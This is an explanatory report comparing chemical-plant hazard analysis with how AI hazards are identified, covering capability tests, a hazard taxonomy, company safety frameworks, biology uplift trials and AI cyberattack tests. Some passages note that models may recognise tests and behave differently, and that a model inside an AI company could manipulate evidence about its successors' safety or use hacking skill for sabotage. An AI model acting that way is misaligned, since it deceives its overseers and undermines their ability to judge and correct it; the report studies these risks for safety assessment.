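Regulators use the quantity of chemicals on a site to decide whether it needs close attention, rather than first drawing an event tree for every tank. Quantity is a proxy, much like the capability thresholds that AI developers use.

In the European Union, the rules come from *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976. A site with at least 50 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water) falls under the lower tier of rules, and one with at least 200 tonnes under the upper tier, which adds duties such as writing a detailed safety report. The directive also counts dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, even if they aren't normally on site.

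The threshold for ammonia is much lower in the United States, where the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets it at 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes, in a single process. For ammonia dissolved in water at a concentration of 20 per cent or more, it is 20,000 pounds, according to a copy of the list that Forsyth County publishes. The European lower tier is about 11 times the American figure for pure ammonia. Both thresholds are decisions about how many sites to regulate and how strictly, rather than points where ammonia suddenly becomes dangerous.

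Still, quantity is a fairly good guide to harm. A tank can't release more ammonia than it holds, so the inventory limits the harm, and the substance largely determines the type of injury. Regulators also adjust the threshold to the substance. The thresholds in EPA's (1994) list of 77 toxic substances ranged from 500 to 20,000 pounds. Ecesis' *RMP Regulated Substances*, a compliance guide, explains that EPA chose those substances for their acute toxicity, their vapour pressure (how readily they become gas) and their accident history. These properties account for much of what happens between the tank and the lungs. The remaining factors, such as the wind and the distance to the nearest house, don't depend on anyone deciding to misuse the ammonia.

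The conversion is far from exact, because the threshold doesn't account for the surroundings and the danger doesn't grow in proportion to the quantity. For a burst 100-tonne pressurised tank on a calm night, the teams in Lauridsen and colleagues gave estimates of the farthest distance at which the air would reach 6,200 parts per million that ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, which held 150 times as much, the estimates ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. An assessor who knew only the tonnage would expect a much bigger difference. The threshold is still useful for picking out sites for a closer look, because it is easy to apply and hard to dispute, and assessors will find its worst errors when they do the full calculation.

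### Bhopal

The inventory is less useful for predicting whether the safeguards will work. On the night of 2 December 1984, at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides. The reaction heated the liquid and raised the pressure, and a cloud of toxic gas drifted over the crowded settlements nearby. The gas killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands.

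The plant had equipment for this kind of emergency. A refrigeration system could have kept the tank cool and slowed the reaction, but management had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas was on standby. A flare that should have burned the gas could not be used because workers had removed a section of its pipe for repair. Few of the neighbours knew what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked.

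The failures of these safeguards had a common source in the way the company ran the plant, so they were far from independent. This is the relief-valve problem from the fault tree on a much larger scale. A bow-tie diagram of the plant would have shown each safeguard as a barrier, and an analyst who gave each barrier a small, independent chance of failing would have calculated a tiny probability for what happened.

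The tank still counts as tightly coupled, since no further choices stood between the escaping gas and the people it killed. The failures weakened the connection between the tank's contents and the likelihood of a disaster. Anyone who knew about the 40 tonnes could have predicted what kind of harm a leak would do, but to predict how probable a leak was, they would have needed to know about maintenance, budgets and staffing. There is even disagreement about how the water first got into the tank. Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker put it in deliberately, while other investigators blamed a botched pipe-cleaning job. The disaster was an accident from beginning to end only if the second explanation is right.

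Near misses can reveal such problems before they cause an accident, but someone has to act on them. Paté-Cornell gives the example of BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. Because the well had not yet failed, the crew hoped it wouldn't.

### How far expert estimates diverge

The best evidence on the accuracy of these calculations comes from the study by Lauridsen and colleagues, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven European teams, including regulators, consultants and university engineers, each analysed the same ammonia plant. They received the same documents, shared one site visit and could question the staff. The coordinators changed the surroundings and the weather data to hide the plant's identity, and invented a denser population nearby so that differences between the teams' results would show clearly.

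The seven teams' scenarios differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important ones. Some teams worked down from a major accident to its causes, some worked up from small deviations with HAZOP and similar methods, and others used checklists of possible releases.

The teams' first estimates of how often each accident would happen differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Some of the disagreement had trivial causes. For example, one team counted 10 metres of a pipe where another counted nearly a kilometre. After the coordinators fixed the pipe lengths, the number of deliveries and similar facts, most of the ranges shrank to one or two orders of magnitude. The range stayed wider for how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would break or come loose. The highest estimate came from a team that had divided this event into four causes. Published failure data existed for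 only one of them, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of a truck unloading arm breaking or coming loose (after the facts were fixed) | 0.00000015 | 0.0021 |
| Distance at which air reaches 6,200 parts per million after a ship's tank ruptures | 65 m | 10,000 m |
| Average distance from the plant at which the risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year | 125 m | 1,310 m |
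| Average distance from the plant at which the risk of death is 1 in a million a year | 820 m | 1,676 m |
| Deaths in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year | 20 | 2,000 |

The physics of a spill from the ship's tank is unsettled. Ammonia that spills onto water partly dissolves and partly evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. For the refrigerated tank, the main problem was that the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole tank disappeared and released its contents at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that only part of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any frequency estimate or dispersion model.

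Errors of this size can change decisions. If the true frequency of the pipe break in the event tree were a hundred times higher, the resident's risk would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit. A planner near the real plant would have kept houses either 125 metres or more than a kilometre away, depending on which team they hired. The study probably understates the problem because it left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which were what went wrong at Bhopal. On the other hand, the teams had less help from the plant's staff than they would normally get in a real assessment.

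The six teams that calculated probabilities agreed much more on the order of the accidents than on their frequencies. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and most of them agreed on the most likely one. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident, without considering how reliable each barrier was, and its ranking was completely different. The probabilities were therefore useful even when they were wrong by a factor of ten or more, because an operator deciding whether to replace a pipe or an unloading arm first mainly needs to know which is worse.

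Better models have not removed the disagreement. In *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, Gant and colleagues (2025) asked 21 teams to predict the concentrations in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s, in which researchers released ammonia outdoors and measured the cloud. At a given distance, the predictions spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements, and teams using the same model mostly got different answers. With suitable inputs, however, most models came within the usual limits of acceptable error, and simple charts sometimes did as well as detailed simulations of the airflow. Without the trials, nobody would have known which predictions to trust. Researchers are now using the results to plan further ammonia releases in the United States, in the Jack Rabbit III programme.

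## How AI capabilities and knowledge domains are identified as hazards

The operators of an ammonia plant know what their tank holds because they bought it and can read the gauge, but AI developers have no such record of what a general-purpose model can do. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers grow these models from computing power and data. An automatic process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit the data, and nobody designs the individual parts. No blueprint therefore shows whether a model can find flaws in hospital software, so developers have to test it on that task.

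The closest equivalent to a chemical plant's delivery record is an AI model's training data. Feakins and colleagues trace a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons to texts on related topics in that data, and think there is too much data to design the problem out completely. Listing the texts would not identify all of the model's abilities, because it may combine a networking manual with some programming lessons and become able to do something that neither describes. Chemists can usually work out which new substances would form if a process went out of control, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which abilities a model will develop in training.

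### What tests can find

Testing an ability is also less reliable than reading a gauge, and the errors mostly go one way. Suppose E is every possible way of getting a model to do a task, including every wording of the request, every tool and every number of attempts. Testers try only some of these, T. Since T is part of E,

best result in T ≤ best result in E

and the test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues apply this point to standard benchmarks, to tests for dangerous abilities and to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A failed attempt to show an ability does not prove that it is absent, and they expect testers to miss part of a model's ability as a matter of course.

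Repeating the test improves the estimate of a model's success rate only under the conditions tested. Suppose testers ask a model for a working attack 100 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 3 per cent, because a model that succeeded 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of failing 100 times in a row. That bound does not cover different wording or tools, such as a program that lets the model try out its attacks.

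A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

However, the lower bound applies only to the task tested. A model may do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training, or because the practice network was easier to break into than a real one. Touzet and colleagues add that a benchmark score probably reflects several abilities, so testers can't always tell which one they have found. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate a danger as well as miss it.

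Even a complete list of an AI system's abilities would not identify its dangers, because the same ability can have both harmless and harmful uses. In a chemical inventory, the entry "anhydrous ammonia" corresponds to a short list of possible injuries. The entry "writes persuasively" would cover selling insurance, encouraging people to get vaccinated and talking a bank clerk into approving a fraudulent transfer, and a developer can't remove the third use without affecting the first two. The list would also go out of date quickly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what AI systems can do depends on the context, the prompts, the tools connected to them and the other software they work with. A customer can change all of these without changing the model.

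### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way an AI system could cause harm. Their *aspect-oriented hazard analysis* instead samples the possibilities systematically, using a taxonomy of the system's characteristics and surroundings, which they call aspects. The framework's website publishes the taxonomy's top three levels, organised into four categories, in *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*.

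| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, situational awareness, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | The fields it knows about | Software and AI engineering, life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | What its surroundings let it do | Access to tools, release process, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm finally occurs | People's bodies, public infrastructure, ecosystems |

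The last category has no counterpart in a chemical inventory, which lists the chemicals in a tank but not what they could harm, such as the lungs of people nearby. Including it lets an assessor ask both what an ability could lead to and what a particular harm would require.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards, for five levels in all. One path runs from domain knowledge through high-risk knowledge domains, social sciences, and psychology and cognitive science to phishing messages that an AI system tailors to one person. Wisakanto and colleagues reach this hazard by taking phishing from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and asking what AI would add to this technique. They call such entries near the bottom of the hierarchy hazards, and they call the knowledge of psychology a "source aspect".

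The upper levels are meant to cover the whole field, but the entries at the bottom are only examples. Assessors have to add their own from incident databases, specialist catalogues and conversations with experts. The categories also overlap, so the same hazard may appear twice. This takes some extra time, but missing a hazard is a much bigger problem.

The framework gives up depth to get this breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems right for the first stage of an assessment, because analysts can return to a poorly described hazard in later steps, which place each scenario in bands of likelihood and severity, but not to a hazard they left off the list.

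The most obvious gap is that propensities have no category of their own, although some entries under capabilities, such as "persistence of intent", are close to propensities. An assessor who follows the headings could therefore overlook how readily a model helps with a break-in.

### Computer security as an example

The taxonomy only shows assessors where to look. They identify the hazards through three procedures: bottleneck analysis, competence–incompetence analysis and aspect interaction analysis. Suppose a developer sells the computer security expert from the hospital example as a chat assistant that cannot run programs or reach the internet.

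*Bottleneck analysis* examines one aspect at a time to identify what would become possible if it rose to the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stayed the same. This is somewhat like applying the HAZOP guideword "more" to each aspect. With a student's knowledge of security, the assistant can explain flaws that other people have already published, which pose little risk to a hospital that installs its updates. With a professional's knowledge, it can adapt a published attack to the software the hospital runs, which leaves the hospital less time to update. With the knowledge of the best specialists, it can find flaws that nobody has reported, and prompt updating no longer protects the hospital because no update exists for them.

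The last step matters most because it opens a new route to harm instead of making an old one slightly easier. The assessor then repeats the exercise with other aspects. If the assistant has only a professional's knowledge but gains permission to run programs on a network, it can carry out attacks it could previously only describe. If the AI system stays the same but the hospital has no working backups, even a simple attack may stop admissions.

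Holding everything else fixed is artificial, since training that improves a model's knowledge of security will probably improve its programming too. The "highest plausible level" is also hard to set when tests show only the lowest plausible level. Assessors have to guess how much better the model would do with more effort or better tools, and their guesses may differ widely.

*Competence–incompetence analysis* separates harm from doing something well from harm from doing it badly. The assistant might write a working attack for a criminal (a competence-based hazard). It might also suggest a repair that leaves the flaw open or crashes the patient records system (an incompetence-based hazard). The two can combine in a version with network access, which might be excellent at breaking into systems but poor at recognising which ones its user has permission to test, and so break into a real hospital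 during an exercise.

A HAZOP is a search for deviations, so it could easily miss competence-based hazards. An assistant that writes a working attack on request deviates, at most, from a rule against doing so. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and consider them harder to find, because common measures such as accuracy detect only failures. The idea is familiar to safety engineers. Khlaaf argues that safety has to cover harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended, and criticises AI developers for treating a system that meets its purpose as a safe one.

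*Aspect interaction analysis* examines how two aspects can combine to open a new route to harm, amplify an existing one or change its character. Combining knowledge of security with knowledge of psychology opens a new route, because an attacker can trick a nurse into revealing a password without needing a software flaw. Speed and scale amplify an existing route, because an attacker with security knowledge can then target a thousand hospitals instead of one. Adding control over physical equipment to security knowledge can change the character of the harm from theft of records to physical injury.

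This procedure quickly becomes unmanageable. The published taxonomy has five high-risk knowledge domains, six affordances and 18 impact domains, which make 29 aspects, not counting capabilities. These form 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to examine pairs systematically and to deal with larger groups mainly by cataloguing known or imagined threats. But one of their examples of a dangerous combination has three parts: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. Assessors would find this combination by examining pairs only if one of its pairs already looked suspicious.

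It would be useful to know whether different teams using the taxonomy find the same hazards. The seven teams that analysed the ammonia plant all found the most important accidents, but there is less reason to expect such agreement for an AI model, because the assessors write the bottom of the taxonomy themselves.

### The shorter lists of companies and regulators

AI developers' own safety frameworks cover much less. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on a page it updated on 2 December. It has four entries:

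1. AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
2. AI systems that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
3. misaligned AI systems, which may pursue goals that their developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings
4. AI systems that automate or greatly speed up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security

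The two entries on weapons each describe an ability and the people who would use it. In the first, the user is someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and in the second, it is a team with millions of dollars. Neither entry specifies which tools the model has or where it runs. The policy treats access mainly as a safeguard, through controls on which trusted users can get past the filters. This makes it easy to overlook a customer who gives the model new tools after the assessment.

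The entry on misalignment, by contrast, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. Only the last of these conditions is a capability, which is presumably why Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". The entry is close to what an aspect interaction analysis would produce.

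The fourth entry names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats and because AI research is easier to assess than the other fields. The risk of speeding up other threats is a reason to put AI research at the top of the list. Choosing what to test because it is easier to assess is a common temptation in this field, and Touzet and colleagues complain that what analysts quantify often depends more on what they can measure than on which risks matter most.

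None of the four entries is about skill at attacking computers. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other concerns through its usage policy and separate research. A model that helps a criminal attack one hospital's computers is therefore largely outside this list, although the same skill could be relevant to the third entry if the model used it for sabotage.

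The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access", a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

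This definition assumes affordances. It describes what the model could do if someone gave it the tools, without specifying who has them. That is reasonable for a warning, because a user may well supply the tools later. It is less helpful for comparing two deployments of the same model with different access, because the definition gives both the same capability.

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around "Critical Capability Levels". In the September 2025 version, these levels covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and the framework also addressed misalignment. Feakins and colleagues compare such levels to the safety integrity levels that engineers set for protective equipment. However, engineers derive their levels from a risk assessment, whereas AI companies usually start from the capability.

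The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the broadest of these lists. It groups sources of systemic risk under three headings: capabilities, propensities, and affordances together with other sources. The third heading includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model, the number of users and how easily someone can remove the safeguards. Unlike the taxonomy, the Code gives propensities their own heading, and it counts deployment conditions among the sources of risk from the start. But the list includes no method for combining these sources. The Code also names four risks that developers who sign it must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

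A company can test everything on a short list thoroughly before each release. But the AI lists depend much more on judgements about disasters that haven't happened than chemical regulators' lists do. Wisakanto and colleagues criticised company policies in 2025 for focusing on misuse and a few technical abilities while neglecting systemic harms and the interactions between capabilities. Anthropic's current policy addresses a small part of this criticism, because the company now has to publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can dispute the choice.

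### Whether a capability is a hazard at all

These lists all rest on the assumption that it makes sense to begin with what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues define a hazard as the source of risk and describe capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves", so a capability is a hazard in their terms. It is also a hazard under Guide 51, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Touzet and colleagues object to treating a capability score as a measure of risk.

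Feakins and colleagues raise a deeper objection from safety engineering. They hold that safety management always begins by describing the system and its context, and only then identifies the hazards. They criticize much of the work on AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, for concentrating on capabilities and on tests shortly before release. An aircraft is safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it passed a test, which is only one step among many.

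Khlaaf similarly argues that assessing the risks of a general-purpose model is intractable without a defined set of operating conditions, because the model has many possible uses and each brings its own risks. She proposes defining these conditions with an *operational design domain*, an idea from self-driving cars. A car's developers might specify the roads, speeds and weather in which it should drive safely. Assessors then look for hazards within those limits and for ways the car could end up outside them.

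Identifying hazards from the details of a deployment works well when a hospital's own staff use an AI model to look for security flaws. If the model can scan the hospital's network but can't change anything, and two engineers read its reports, an assessor can ask whether a scan could crash a patient monitor, whether a report could leak and whether the engineers would notice a wrong result. These recognisable hazards seem more specific than "expertise in computer security", since each has a person who might get hurt and someone who could prevent it.

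But the model's developer has thousands of other customers and doesn't know what most of them will do. Ziosi and colleagues stress that assessors have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues add that asking for a clear context can make matters worse, because assessors who need a manageable safety argument may choose a context narrower than the system's actual use and so leave out some of the risks. The hospital's assessment would be correct about the two engineers but would miss a criminal who bought access to the same model the next day.

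A safety engineer could reply that a model should be restricted if its developer can't say where it will be used. No regulator would approve a chemical tank whose owner couldn't say where it would stand. This is a fair point, but a general-purpose model is useful largely because people can apply it to things its developer never thought of, and restrictions would limit that. Restrictions also work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who can download it and run it on their own computers can ignore the operating limits.

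How far an assessor can specify the context therefore depends on who controls the deployment. A company that uses a model internally can list the systems it reaches and the people who check its work. A company that sells access online can list some uses, forbid others and monitor for unexpected ones. A company that lets anyone download the model can do little more than describe the model's capabilities and consider who might want them.

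Anthropic's recent work shows that the danger a model poses can depend on where it is used, which an assessment of capabilities alone would miss. Its *Risk Report* assesses internal and external use separately, and rates catastrophic harm from most forms of misalignment as less likely from external use. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* suggests why. A model used inside an AI company may have the chance to influence how the company trains its successors, and to manipulate the evidence about whether they are safe. Most customers can't give a model that opportunity.

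Assessors can therefore reasonably call a capability a hazard, provided they record the conditions along with it. In a hazard list, "Finds unknown software flaws when it can run programs, and can use them without approval on any network it reaches" is a better entry than "Finds unknown software flaws" because it includes conditions that the hospital and the developer can change. If nobody knows the conditions, assessors should record that too. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios is a sensible place for uses that nobody has thought of, and it will be large for a general-purpose model.

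## How closely AI capabilities have tracked real harm

A hazard list doesn't show how often each hazard leads to harm. Engineers can learn this about ammonia from decades of leaks. AI has a much shorter history, and the evidence is scattered across news reports of incidents, trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, tests on simulated networks and, since the summer of 2026, a number of real intrusions.

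### AI incidents and model capability

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that the risk of harm from AI had so far correlated only weakly with what models can do. Hoffmann used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that depends on news reports. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by the time of the review.

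CSET researchers examined more than 200 incidents and traced the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. They counted a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from these chains of events. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from a working system in an unsuitable setting. Because the first incidents were not randomly selected, Hoffmann checked the categories against a random sample of 200 more. AI failures, such as errors and biased results, contributed to 89 of these. In 48 cases somebody had used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose.

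Many of the examples involve simple systems with a single purpose. A testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, yet ETS still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. The software performed poorly, and it did this much damage because people acted on its results. The staff check added a human decision before a result was invalidated, but it gave test-takers little protection.

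Cases like this led Hoffmann to argue that an AI system's context and governance predict harm better than its capability does. But Hoffmann did not score the systems' capabilities or calculate a correlation, and calculating one from incident counts also requires the number of systems in use. Suppose 10,000 simple systems cause 100 incidents and 100 advanced systems cause 10. The simple systems cause more than 90 per cent of the incidents, but each advanced system is ten times as likely to cause one.

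Hoffmann acknowledges that the database also has gaps. Journalists report what attracts attention, outsiders often can't tell which model was involved, and some harms, such as the effect of relying on AI at school, never appear as a single event. The review is good evidence that harm doesn't require a capable model, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model adds little risk, because the most capable models of 2025 were new and could not yet do many of the things that worry AI developers.

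### Biology in tests, on paper and in the laboratory

AI models did well on biology tests before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that tests them, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

A knowledge benchmark like this is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The 94 per cent figure is the model's rank against experts, not its score. If the questions are hard enough, a model can beat most experts and still get many wrong. Neither number is a probability of harm. The benchmark doesn't measure how many people would want to cause an outbreak, how many of those would ask a model for help, or what they could do with its answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025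 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that benchmarks also omit manual skill and a novice's ability to get a correct answer out of the model.

Scientific knowledge also does not ensure good decisions about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 40 per cent of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could get a low mark, but the gap between the models' knowledge and their judgement is still large.

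Uplift trials come closer to measuring AI's contribution to harm, because they compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write attack plans, which experts then rated. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection ran a smaller trial, also of written plans. Only Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory.

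| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | AI against internet only | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 non-experts | AI against internet search | A written plan | No material uplift |
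| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | One AI model against another | A written plan, in five hours | No statistically significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | AI and internet against internet only | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without; ratio 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The first result is large, but even on a computer, the novices with AI did worse than the models alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

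Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at Amazon, recruited 527 people for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned without AI, another used it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. The researchers called an improvement "material" if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a retest.

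The biology ratings show that good instruction does not guarantee a workable plan. The experts judged that the AI's instruction reached expert level in 19 per cent of the plans it had helped with, but they put the average chance that such a plan would end in the delivery of a weapon at about 7 per cent. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 7 per cent is an estimate rather than an observed rate. The test for material uplift is strict. A model that helped people start a plan but not revise one would not meet it, so a finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out some uplift.

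Reflection's trial supports much less. The company says that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier, and that it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial can't show even that, because it compared two AI models with each other. If both had helped a great deal, the difference between them could still have been zero.

In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave 77 people access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and gave another 76 only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it.

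The partial results favour AI slightly. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helps at all. The trial's original plan did not include this analysis, so it is more a reason to run another trial than a finding to rely on.

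Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that wrong advice from the AI explained many failures that might have been put down to poor hands-on skill. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a choice that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed the AI's wrong advice.

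Sixty people in the AI group reached the choice. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That is a generous estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. The laboratory result therefore describes the models of mid-2025 and gives little reassurance about later ones.

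The trials also do not show that moving from a computer to a laboratory shrinks the benefit of AI by a fixed amount. They used different models, tasks and measures of success, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly. A real attacker may have more than eight weeks, or colleagues to help, but may not have the fully equipped laboratory that Hong and colleagues provided. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside them.

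In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the wet-lab trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to keep much of the laboratory uplift from leading to harm.

### Computer security tests and real attacks

A capable model can carry out much more of an attack on a computer network than of an attack that needs a laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted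 way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated 50 dollars in computing. If the runs were independent, this result gives about 95 per cent confidence that the model's success rate on this network is above 78 per cent (0.78^12 is about 0.05).

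The test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A real team might notice an intruder within those five hours and cut off its access.

The lack of defenders in AISI's test may matter more than it first appears, because Astra had improved very little at evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the first Astra model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, but success at evasion rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it still judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Its targets differed from AISI's network, so neither result can be used to correct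 the other.

AISI measured the chance that an attack works once somebody has decided to launch it against an unwatched network. Assessors have to look at real attacks to learn how often people make that decision, and for most of 2026 the rise they expected did not appear. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

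Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers were using software built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

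The two November reports conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns whether exploitation had kept pace with the surge in newly found flaws, and the second concerns attacks that use AI, mostly against familiar weaknesses. Attackers can use AI in more attacks without exploiting many of the newly found flaws.

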